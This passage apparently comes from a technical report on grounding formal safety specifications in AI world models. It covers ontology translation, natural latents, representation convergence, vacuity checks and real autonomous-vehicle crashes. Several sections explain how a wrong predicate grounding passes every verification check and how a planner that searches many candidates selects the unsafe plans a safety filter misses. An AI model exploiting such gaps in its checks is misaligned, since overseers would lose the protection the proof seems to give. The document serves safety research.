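De Blanc tested the method on a robot that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and then discovers that there are five. The robot can move left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. A simple search, which started from random values and kept any change that improved the score, found several local optima. The best result of ten runs was this φ:

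| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot's goal was to stand at the right end, which is (0, 0, 0, 1) in the old model. Multiplying by φ gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), which is the right end of the longer corridor. This case was easy because the right end has its own sensor reading in both models.

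The middle cells all produce the same reading, so φ can distinguish them only by how the robot moves between them. The predicate "in the third cell", (0, 0, 1, 0), becomes (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0). A specification needs a yes or no for new cell 3, so someone has to choose a threshold. At 0.5, new cell 3 counts as the second cell, whose value there is 0.503, but not as the third. This difference is arbitrary because the corridor is symmetric, and the mirror image of this φ has exactly the same score but gives the opposite result.

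The right threshold depends on the rule. If the robot must never enter the third cell, a low threshold is safer, because it forbids both new cell 3 and new cell 4. If the robot must visit the third cell, a high threshold is safer, because only new cell 4 counts as a visit. The two models contain no information about which rule people have in mind.

Even the best translation predicts some moves poorly. If the robot is in new cell 3 and moves right, it should arrive in new cell 4. The translation places it about equally in old cells 2 and 3, the move takes it to old cells 3 and 4, and φ⁻¹ converts these into probabilities of 0.50 for new cell 5, 0.36 for new cell 4 and 0.14 for new cell 3. The correct cell gets only 0.36, which adds log₂(1/0.36), or about 1.5 bits, to the score.

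De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. He also leaves open what to do when the sensors change, the models use time steps of different lengths, or states are continuous. In an online discussion titled *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader objected that he gives no reason for choosing this divergence, which is not symmetric. Another thought it was premature to look for any algorithm while so many philosophical questions remained open.

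### Two rooms that behave alike

A better measure of similarity might answer the objection about the divergence, but it cannot help when a model has a symmetry. Suppose hotel staff place a cleaning robot in one of two identical rooms. The robot can move between the door and the window, and its sensors detect only whether it is next to the door or the window. In the old model, the rooms are A and B, and the specification forbids A because a guest is asleep there. The new model stores a code, 17 or 18, that the staff enter, and it predicts the robot's movements perfectly in both rooms.

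One translation matches 17 with A and 18 with B, and another matches 17 with B and 18 with A. Each model simulates the other without error under either translation, so both translations get a perfect score of zero. But one of them has the robot cleaning in the room where the guest is sleeping.

The same argument works for imperfect translations. Let σ be the matrix that swaps the states of room A with those of room B. Since the rooms behave alike, σ⁻¹T₀^xσ = T₀^x for every action, and A₀σ = A₀. Now replace φ by σφ, and φ⁻¹ by φ⁻¹σ⁻¹. The first term of the score contains

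φ⁻¹σ⁻¹T₀^xσφ = φ⁻¹T₀^xφ,

so it does not change, and the other terms do not change either. Any other score that depends only on the models' matrices has the same problem, because swapping the names A and B leaves all the matrices as they were.

De Blanc requires that a translation depend only on the structure of the models, not on how people label the states. He also requires that it match states one to one when two models have the same structure. No method can meet both requirements here. A method that ignores labels must treat A and B alike, so it assigns each code half to A and half to B. The predicate "in room A" then has the value 0.5 everywhere, and a cautious threshold forbids both rooms.

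Real rooms usually differ in some way. For example, the guest may snore. Suppose the robot's microphone picks up a noise 2% of the time in room A and 1% in room B, and both models contain these figures. The correct translation now scores better than the one that swaps the rooms, but only by about 0.04 bits in total, whereas a single badly predicted move in the corridor worsens the score by 1.5 bits. A search that stops at a local optimum could easily miss such a small difference.

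If a member of staff said that code 17 is room A, that single label would resolve the ambiguity, as it would for the swapped concepts in reasoning shortcuts.

### Variables that every model must contain

De Blanc's example of temperature suggests a different approach. A thermometer gives nearly the same reading in any part of a room, whether its user believes in classical or quantum physics. Wentworth and Lorell generalise this by asking which variables in one model are guaranteed to have counterparts in another.

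Translating between two models is difficult because of indeterminacy, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known. Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have completely different internal structures. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives the example of Alice, who models a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and Bob, who predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. Alice's model has a variable for the die's bias, but it is not obvious that Bob's does.

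Let X₁ and X₂ be two things that both of them can observe, such as the detailed states of two separate parts of a gas. A latent variable, or latent for short, is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without being one of them. Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions on a latent Λ:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each observation determines Λ by itself, so H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

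A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas approximately meets both. Either part of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, and once it is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one part give almost no information about those in the other. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph, but it does not mediate between patches that also share a shape or a shadow.

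Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that mediates between the two variables. By the theorem, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

If Alice's latent is redundant, it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, and independent variables that are always equal must be constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines a single value of Alice's.

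For the converse, suppose Alice's latent is a function of every latent that Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, which mediates trivially because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂, so it is redundant.

The first half of this proof needs redundancy from Alice and mediation from Bob, but not mediation from Alice. This matters for specifications, where Alice is the person who wrote the rule and Bob is the network, because "a pedestrian is ahead" does not explain everything that two cameras have in common. If each camera alone determines whether there is a pedestrian, and the network's latent state Z accounts for everything the cameras share, then H(ped | Z) = 0 and a correct grounding exists.

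Observations from a second time can replace those from a second camera. A world model's latent state should summarise the past well enough to predict the future, so it should mediate between past and future observations. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which one part of the state almost never changes over some period while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. They expect this stable part to be an approximate natural latent between the start and the end of the period. Things that persist and leave traces both before and after the present are therefore good candidates for translation.

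### The effect of noise

Real observations rarely determine anything exactly, so the theorem has an approximate version. Let ε_med be the mediation error, the information in bits that the two observations still share once Bob's latent Λ_B is known. Let ε_red be the redundancy error, the largest uncertainty about Alice's latent Λ_A that remains after one observation. Then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

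Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_med is zero. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant because the second batch usually has the same majority, except when the coin is almost fair. A bias within about 0.03 of one half has a prior probability of 6%, and the majority is then close to a toss-up, so the uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058.

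The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but not useless. The bound gets looser as the number of observations grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many coin flips or die rolls into two large batches instead of treating each as a separate observation.

Later work shows how important approximation is. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects natural latents to two older measures. The Gács–Körner measure is the size of the largest variable that two people can each compute with certainty from their own observation. The Wyner measure is the least information a variable needs to explain all the dependence between the observations. The information the observations share always lies between these two measures, and an exact natural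 latent exists only when all three quantities are equal.

Very little noise can make the amount of information two observers share differ from the amount they can both extract with certainty. If Alice and Bob see the same random bit, both amounts are one bit. If a random bit replaces Bob's 1% of the time, they still share 0.955 bits, but the amount they can both extract with certainty drops to zero. Every combination of observations is now possible, so the only function on which they are certain to agree is a constant.

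*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates how small the errors can be when two observations follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. It measures redundancy by how much information the second observation adds about the latent once the first is known. If the latent explains all the dependence, this amount is at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits for the worse of the two observations. At ρ = 0.5 this minimum is about 0.29 bits, although the observations share only 0.21 bits. It grows towards half a bit as the observations become more alike, and disappears only when they are identical. If the latent may leave some dependence unexplained, the larger of the two errors can fall to about 0.2 bits for highly correlated observations, but no further.

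The biased die has the same problem. Wentworth and Lorell give the bias as an example of an approximate natural latent between two batches of rolls. A second batch of equal size halves the variance of an estimate of the bias, which adds half a bit of information, however long the batches are, so the exact bias never becomes redundant in this sense. The coin's majority comes much closer to being redundant because it is a yes-or-no property and most coins are far from the boundary. This is fairly encouraging for specifications, since predicates are also yes-or-no properties and need only redundancy. The errors then concentrate in cases near the boundary, such as a vessel whose pressure is very close to the limit.

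The half-bit result also allows a natural latent to contain random noise, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about latents that the observations determine. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claimed in August 2025 that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, an approximate deterministic one exists with comparable error. One step of the proof was invalid, and a new proof appeared on 11 August 2026.

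### When predictions are only nearly equal

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not in the assumption that both models make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* has a counterexample with a channel that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output is noise unrelated to the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is an exact copy. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

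Alice's and Bob's predictions diverge by about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny for a channel of this size. In Alice's model, the input and output have nothing in common, so the empty latent is natural. In Bob's model, the whole message is a natural latent. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, but Alice's contains no information and Bob's contains a million bits. A small divergence between two models therefore does not guarantee that their natural latents are similar.

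Some readers were not worried by this. One replied that Alice and Bob live in very different worlds as far as they know, and that the experience of people and AI systems probably doesn't differ in this way. The post also partly repairs the problem by drawing fresh copies of the observations to build each latent. In the example, Alice and Bob then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the channel. A general bound exists, but it gets worse as the number of observations grows.

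Agreement between the two models about X₁ and X₂ is enough for a specification, even if they disagree about everything else. A person and a network may well predict the same readings from two pressure gauges. They are less likely to agree in the vault, where the network correctly predicts that a series of actions will hack the camera and the person considers hacking very unlikely.

### A guarantee without a map

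Even under ideal conditions, the theorem shows only that Alice's latent is some function of Bob's, and it does not limit how complicated that function is. If Bob is a network with a billion internal variables, the function may depend on all of them. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents.

In *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA*, Han, Matthes and Shen (2026) make some progress on the search. They study several observations of the same hidden variables, where each observation also contains its own noise and has passed through an unknown nonlinear function. Under certain statistical assumptions, they prove that a method based on correlations between the observations can recover the space in which the shared variables lie. They do not try to recover the individual variables,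 because that problem has no unique solution. An engineer could learn that "pedestrian" and "red light" lie in a certain two-dimensional space and still have to find out which direction represents each.

Redundancy also limits where the theorem is useful. If a person can read the predicate from X₁, they can label every scene in which X₁ is available, and an ordinary probe trained on those labels may be enough. The theorem is more useful when the observations are possible but expensive. In the vault, X₁ and X₂ could be two independent physical inspections of the diamond. If both would give the right answer, and the network's latent state accounts for everything their results have in common, then the latent state determines whether the diamond is there, even on days when nobody inspects it and the camera is hacked. This also requires that both models make the same predictions about the inspections,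 and that no thief leaves a fake that passes them.

### A hazard worth 0.0015 bits

The errors in the theorem are averages, so rare cases barely affect them, as with the test of whether a predicate can be expressed. If a hazard is present in one scene out of 10,000, someone who knows only this frequency has an uncertainty of

0.0001 × log₂(10,000) + 0.9999 × log₂(1/0.9999) ≈ 0.0015 bits.

This is the most information any variable can give her about the hazard. The guarantee for the coin, 0.12 bits, is about 80 times as large. Even a stricter guarantee of 0.01 bits would allow a network whose latent state contains no information about the hazard.

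The redundancy condition is equally easy to meet for the wrong reason, because H(hazard | X₁) can never exceed 0.0015 bits, even if X₁ has nothing to do with the hazard. Every rare hazard therefore counts as approximately redundant over any pair of observations.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* warns that low average uncertainty may not give a function that is right with high probability. Low average uncertainty is enough for a yes-or-no predicate, because the best grounding is wrong in at most H/2 of all scenes, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. But to guarantee that a grounding misses at most 1% of these hazards, H must be below 0.000002 bits, a 60,000th of the guarantee for the coin.

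Applying the theorem to a distribution in which half of the scenes contain the hazard can make the guarantee more useful. The predicate then has one bit of entropy, and an error of 0.01 bits means the best grounding is wrong in at most 0.5% of scenes. However, under the new distribution, the two models must still make the same predictions and the network's latent state must still mediate. Both conditions are hard to check with few examples of the hazard.

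### Safety terms that might qualify

Whether a safety term is redundant depends on which observations someone chooses. These are some plausible choices for terms from the driving, wax and chemical plant examples, along with the hotel room:

| Term | Two observations | Does each determine the term? |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure above 80 bar | Two gauges on the same vessel | Yes, except close to 80 bar |
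| Valve open | Flow before and after the valve | Only while the pump is running |
| Bus ahead | Two cameras on the car | Nearly always |
| Pedestrian ahead | Two cameras on the car | Not if a van hides her from one of them |
| Wax overheated | Colour video and infrared video | No, because colour does not show temperature |
| Forbidden room | Any sensors in the two rooms | No, if the rooms differ only in what people decided |

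Different observations can determine some of these. A pedestrian behind a van may be visible to a camera across the street, or to the car's own camera a second earlier and a second later. Each of two thermometers in the wax would show whether it is overheating. But the theorem then requires the network to predict what those instruments would show, and there is no reason to expect that from a network trained only on colour video.

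Natural latents work best for large, lasting physical properties, which engineers can already measure, and worst for vague terms such as "harm", whose boundaries people dispute. They therefore seem more useful for choosing a specification's vocabulary than for translating an existing one. An engineer who can write either "pressure above 80 bar" or "unsafe operating state" has a reason to prefer the first.

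### Evidence that networks converge

Wentworth and Lorell also point out that different minds often arrive at similar concepts in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have identified most of the things the words could refer to. Neural networks contain many features that people can interpret, and engineers can sometimes merge parts of different networks. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what two observations share, so a system with limited capacity would benefit from representing it. If networks generally converged on human concepts, finding a translation would be much easier than in the worst case.

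Huh and colleagues proposed the best-known version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in 2024. It holds that as networks become larger and more capable, their internal representations grow more alike, even when one learns from images and another from text, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the prediction to people. If brains share this model, larger and more capable language models should also match brain activity more closely.

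*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) supports a weaker version of the hypothesis. It found that networks converge in their relational structure, both locally and across the whole representation, and that the same pattern holds for video and text. But the convergence of larger models weakened as the researchers required closer agreement on distances. For a specification, this suggests that two networks might agree that a cyclist is more like a pedestrian than like a lorry, but draw the boundary of "pedestrian" in different places.

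*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that training made language models less alike. It compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters using CKA, a score that measures how far two networks agree on which inputs are similar. Trained models scored 0.612, while untrained ones scored 0.864. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and shared data. The similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer, and was greatest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed. These results concern reasoning in language models, but a grounding for "pedestrian" would probably use the kind of input processing where the models did agree.

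Similarity scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites a concern from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) that some of the apparent convergence reflects chance correlations, which become more likely as representations grow.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* adds a philosophical objection, the disjunction problem. If an internal variable responds to pedestrians and also to posters of people, it might represent pedestrians and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "pedestrian or poster" and always be right. Measures based on correlation cannot distinguish these interpretations, and comparing more networks does not help, because two networks that respond to the same posters and overlook the same people with bicycles have a perfect similarity score. The paper suggests analyzing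 how a network uses its representations in a task, which is close to what causal tests attempt. Agreement between networks may still make a translation easier to reuse, because a grounding that works for one is more likely to work for the next, but a mistake in the first grounding can also carry over to every network that shares the representation.

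## How a misgrounded specification passes verification

A grounding that overlooks people with bicycles can transfer from one network to the next with its error intact. Before it reaches a road, though, it also has to get past the checks that engineers run on a specification and on the policy it governs. To see why it can pass all of them, take an accurate world model, the rule G(ped → ¬move), and a grounding g that counts an adult on the crossing as a pedestrian but not a person pushing a bicycle. The policy under test stops only for the adult:

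| Situation | ped as intended | ped under g | move | Rule as intended | Rule under g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult on the crossing | 1 | 1 | 0 | holds | holds |
| Person pushing a bicycle | 1 | 0 | 1 | broken | holds |
| Poster of a person | 0 | 0 | 1 | holds | holds |
| Empty road | 0 | 0 | 1 | holds | holds |

### One wrong predicate and five checks

A parser first checks the formula's syntax, including whether the brackets match, whether each operator has the right number of arguments, and whether each name is on the list of declared predicates. The formula passes. It would also pass if the engineer had called the predicate p17, because the parser treats "ped" as a string of characters and never runs g.

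A satisfiability check then looks for at least one sequence of truth values that makes the formula true, which rules out contradictions such as G(ped ∧ ¬ped). The rule passes because a vehicle that never moves satisfies it. Engineers can also check that some sequence makes the formula false, since a formula that is always true forbids nothing. The rule passes this check too, because a single moment with ped and move both true violates it. Both checks consider every conceivable combination of truth values, so they give the same result whatever ped refers to.

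Model checking uses the grounding g. The program explores every latent state the vehicle can reach under the policy, applies g to each, and searches for one where ped and move are both true. It finds none because g sets ped to 0 for the person with the bicycle. The result is correct for the predicate g defines, and the program has no other definition of "pedestrian" to compare with g's definition.

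When model checking fails, the program returns a counterexample. Engineers often find mistakes in a specification by looking at counterexamples, but this reveals only false alarms. If g counted the poster as a pedestrian, the program would return a scene in which the car drives past a bus shelter, and an engineer would notice the error at once. A pedestrian whom g overlooks never appears in a counterexample. Engineers who correct g only in response to counterexamples will therefore leave the misses in place, and may add more if they raise the classifier's threshold to remove false alarms.

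The verifier can also produce a proof for a separate program to check. For this rule, the proof could be a set I of latent states with three properties: I contains every starting state, the policy never leads out of I, and no state in I has ped and move both true. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the much larger program that found it. This protects well against bugs in the verifier but not at all against a wrong g, because the checker tests the third property with the same g the model checker used.

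Only the held-out test compares g with human judgement. Suppose it has 5,000 random street scenes, and one street scene in 10,000 shows a person pushing a bicycle. There is about a 61% chance (0.9999^5000) that the test contains no such scene, in which case g gets a perfect score. If it contains one, g still scores 99.98%, which most engineers would accept. If the labellers labelled people pushing bicycles as "cyclist", a larger test would not reveal the error, because g would agree with the labels every time.

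### Well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning

When a program writes the formulas, researchers can measure how little the syntax and satisfiability checks reveal about meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes a system that translates English requirements into linear temporal logic. The system takes a requirement and a description of each predicate, such as "obstacle detection active". A 3-billion-parameter language model writes an intermediate sentence, which for the vehicle would be "always, if ped, then not move", and a parser converts it into a formula by fixed rules. Spot, a program for analysing temporal logic, then checks that the formula is satisfiable and not always true. A repair step tries to correct formulas that fail.

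The test examples came from a collection of 218,871 requirements, each with a reference formula, in 13 fields including cars, aircraft and medical devices. The system's outputs parsed and passed both of Spot's checks in 86.2% of cases. Only 27.8% of all outputs were equivalent to the reference, meaning that exactly the same sequences satisfy both formulas. At least 58% of the outputs therefore passed the checks but differed in meaning from the reference.

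Removing the descriptions of the predicates, the only information about what the symbols stood for, lowered equivalence from 27.8% to 19.3%. The share of parsed formulas that were satisfiable hardly changed, going from 96.8% to 96.2%, so the satisfiability check gave almost no sign of the loss. Repair also turned most failed outputs into acceptable formulas, but only 18.4% of the repaired formulas matched the reference, compared with 29.1% of those that needed no repair.

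Still, passing the checks was somewhat related to getting the meaning right. One training stage rewarded the system for outputs that parsed, passed Spot's checks and needed little repair. Without that stage, equivalence was only 18.2%.

These figures mostly concern wrongly written rules rather than misreference. Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 wrong formulas that had passed the checks. In 41 of them, an operator applied to the wrong part of the formula, as in (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). Another 28 confused similar operators, such as "until" and a weaker version of it. Wrong, missing or invented predicates accounted for 17, and nine failed to use the context correctly. A careful reader could find many of these errors in the formula itself. Some requirements may also be ambiguous, so a formula that differs from the reference could be an acceptable reading.

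In another respect, the experiment is too generous, because even a formula identical to the reference links ped only to an English description. The system does not link that description to camera images or latent states, and that missing link is where the person with the bicycle is misgrounded.

### Rules that hold because nothing triggers them

An implication is true whenever its first part is false. If g never gives ped the value 1, every policy satisfies G(ped → ¬move), just as every controller passes when a specification network labels every image "no". Logicians call this vacuous truth. Spot's check for formulas that are always true does not detect it, because the check uses only the formula, and some conceivable sequence makes ped true even if no sequence in the world model does.

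A vacuity check looks for the problem in the model. It replaces part of the formula with a value that makes the formula harder to satisfy, then runs the model checker again. If the stricter formula also holds, the replaced part had no influence on the result. Replacing ¬move with "false" gives

G(ped → false), which is the same as G ¬ped.

If this holds, the vehicle passed only because g never detected a pedestrian. Replacing ped with "true" gives G ¬move. If that holds, the vehicle passed because it never moves, which is safe but probably not what the customer wanted.

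A vacuous result is not always a mistake. In a tunnel closed to pedestrians, ped should never be true. An engineer has to decide whether the world model describes such a place or the grounding is broken, which is usually easy when the predicate is false everywhere.

The check misses groundings that are only partly wrong. In the four-situation example, G ¬ped fails because of the adult on the crossing, so the check reports no problem. The result would be the same if the world model had 1,000 latent states with pedestrians and g detected only one of them. The model checker can show the engineer the state in which ped was true, and she would notice if it contained a poster instead of a person. But here she would see an adult on a crossing, which g correctly detects as a pedestrian.

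She could repeat the check for particular kinds of pedestrian, such as by asking whether ped and bicycle are ever true together. She would first have to think of bicycles, and she would need a grounding for "bicycle". The check is weaker still for a specification network if the check covers every possible image, because a pattern of random pixels that makes the network output "yes" is enough to pass.

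### How far a proof limits the real risk

None of this makes the proof worthless. It limits the real risk to the extent that the grounding is right, and a short argument shows by how much. For a single trip, define three events:

- V: the vehicle really breaks the rule at some moment.
- V_g: the vehicle breaks the rule according to the grounded predicates.
- E: at least one grounded predicate has the wrong value at some moment.

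If E does not happen, the grounded values match the real ones throughout the trip, so V happens exactly when V_g does. A real violation therefore requires V_g or E, and

P(V) ≤ P(V_g) + P(E).

If the world model is accurate, P(V_g) is the probability that the verifier calculates or bounds. A proof that the rule always holds shows that this probability is zero, so P(V) ≤ P(E), and further verification with the same g cannot tighten that bound. If the world model may be wrong too, the probability of a model error during the trip must be added to the bound as a third term.

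Suppose the probability that some predicate is wrong at any given step is at most η. Then P(E) over n steps is at most nη. With η = 0.0001 and ten evaluations per second, this bound is 10% for a 100-second trip. After 17 minutes it exceeds 100% and no longer constrains P(E).

The limit is loose when errors come in runs, as they usually do on a road. If a person with a bicycle stays in view for five seconds, g is wrong 50 times in a row. With the same η, about one 100-second trip in 500 would contain an error, rather than one in ten. However, long runs are also more dangerous, because a car that overlooks somebody for only a tenth of a second can usually still brake.

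E also includes harmless errors, such as counting a poster as a pedestrian. The bound stays valid if E is restricted to moments when the vehicle breaks the rule and the grounded predicates fail to detect it. This restriction can make P(E) much smaller, but estimating it requires examples of the situations that g fails to detect.

These probabilities refer to trips under the certified policy, but engineers usually measure η on scenes recorded with a different driver. If the new policy encounters some kinds of scene up to 50 times as often as they appear in the recordings, its error rate can be up to 50 times the measured rate. This might happen by accident, for instance if the policy prefers a street next to a bicycle shop, but a search for high-scoring plans can shift the mix of scenes much more thoroughly.

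### Choosing the best plan that passes

Suppose a planner generates 10,000 candidate plans independently, and each has a 1% chance of being unsafe. The grounding misses 1% of the unsafe plans and has no false alarms. The planner discards every plan that the grounding marks as unsafe and chooses the highest-scoring plan left. Unsafe plans score higher than safe ones, perhaps because they save time by not slowing down for people.

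A plan is both unsafe and marked safe with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If an engineer picks a plan at random from those marked safe, the probability that it is unsafe is

0.0001 / (0.99 + 0.0001), or about 1 in 10,000.

The planner does not pick at random. On average, 100 of its candidates are unsafe and the grounding removes 99 of them. If even one remains, it has the highest score and the planner chooses it. The probability of this is

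1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

The chosen plan is therefore unsafe about 63% of the time, roughly 6,000 times as often as the random one. The grounding is equally accurate in both cases, and only the amount of searching differs:

| Number of candidate plans | Probability that the chosen plan is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% |

The error bound still holds here, because P(E) for the chosen plan is also 63%. It would be wrong to use 1 in 10,000, which is the figure for random plans. To reduce the risk to 1% with 10,000 candidates, the grounding could miss only about one unsafe plan in 10,000, instead of one in 100.

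The example is deliberately unfavourable. If a plan's score were unrelated to its safety, the planner would be no more likely to choose an unsafe plan than the engineer who picks at random. Unlike the plans in the example, real plans are also not independent. In a given street, the grounding may miss every plan that endangers the person with the bicycle, or none of them. If it misses all the unsafe plans in 1% of streets and detects all of them elsewhere, the planner chooses an unsafe plan in about 1% of streets, which is far below 63% but still about 100 times the rate for random plans.

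Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same effect for terms like "harm", where people often substitute a proxy that is easier to measure. The proxy may match human judgement well in normal situations but fail reliably once a system optimises against it, which is known as Goodhart's law. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially for a system that plans well. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that there is no reason to keep optimising them. Such a specification doesn't remove the pressure in the example, because the planner is maximising its task score and the safety rule only determines which plans are available.

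### A person with a bicycle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo under the control of Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the system recorded:

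| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
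| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system used an object's label to predict where the object would go. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow the traffic, and treated "other" objects as stationary. Each time the label changed, the system also discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not use them to detect that she was crossing.

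If an engineer had used this classifier to define ped, the rule G(ped → ¬move) would never have applied to the woman. A log of the approach would have contained no violation involving her, although the car was travelling at over 43 mph until the last 1.2 seconds. The crash shows that a deployed classifier can fail to label a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, even when the car's sensors detect her. Road testing had not fixed this, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and their operators told investigators that they regularly met people crossing outside crosswalks.

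The crash involved an experimental system that relied on a human operator as its backup, so it does not show a formal proof failing. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's inattention while she looked at her phone, and named Uber's poor management of safety risks among the contributing factors. It noted the misclassification in a separate finding about limitations that Uber had not managed adequately. After the system recognised an emergency, it held off braking for a second because Uber, worried about false alarms, had added a delay. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

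The case also differs from misreference in an accurate world model, where the wrong name does not affect the predictions. Here the wrong label made the system predict that a moving object would stay still. A monitor that compared predicted and observed positions might have detected the error if it had kept the earlier positions when the label changed. Uber later changed its software to keep them. In the company's own simulation, the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

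### A frontal collision recorded as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that whether the car stayed still or pulled over after a collision depended partly on where the impact was. The system "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision", so the car pulled over.

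In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the timing of the crash from two reports Cruise had commissioned. The front bumper touched the woman first, but the collision detector registered a side impact. The car stopped 1.78 seconds later, started moving again after about a twentieth of a second, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped again because a wheel was slipping, and had not recognised that anyone was underneath.

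Let front mean "the last collision was frontal". A simplified rule for staying put after such a collision is

G((front ∧ ¬move) → X ¬move),

which requires a car that has stopped after a frontal collision to remain stopped at the next step. With front wrongly false, the car can drive off without breaking the rule. This error has nothing to do with the definition of "pedestrian". The car had classified the woman correctly, though intermittently, until 0.3 seconds before it hit her. A rule can therefore fail through a less conspicuous predicate that nobody thought to test as carefully.

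Such a predicate is also hard to test because the relevant cases are rare. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation, counts 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, only five of which involved a collision. The failing cases are hard even to describe correctly. Cruise told the regulator that the problem could arise when a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car, but Koopman concludes that the woman was at least partly on the bonnet before the car ran over her.

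The evidence for the misclassification comes from Cruise and from the analysis it paid for. NHTSA repeated the company's account but made no finding of its own about the collision type. It closed the case because of the recall and because Cruise had ceased operations. A mapping error also helped to start the pullover, and Koopman argues that the car should not have moved without a remote operator's approval, since a pedestrian had just been hit nearby and had then disappeared from its tracking. On that view, the rule itself was badly chosen, because it based the decision to move on the side of the impact rather than on whether somebody might be under the car.

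As in Tempe, no formal proof was involved. But the technical analysis found no hardware or software failure, and the car responded as it was designed to after a side impact. A verifier that used the collision detector's output to define a frontal impact would have found no violation.

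## Ways to prevent or limit misreference

The Cruise car moved off because its software acted on a detector's incorrect report of where the impact had been. Engineers can guard against such errors in at least six ways. Some make a wrong grounding less likely, and others limit the harm when one occurs.

| Design | How it helps | Main cost | Error it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model in named variables | People can read what the model assumes | Possibly worse predictions | A readable name with the wrong extension |
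| Predicates that can be "unknown" | The system holds back when a grounding is unsure | Blocked safe actions | Confident mistakes |
| Several groundings | One can catch another's miss | More false alarms, more testing | Misses that all of them share |
| Physical or system-level requirements | Fewer predicates need a classifier | Blunt rules | Harms without a physical measure |
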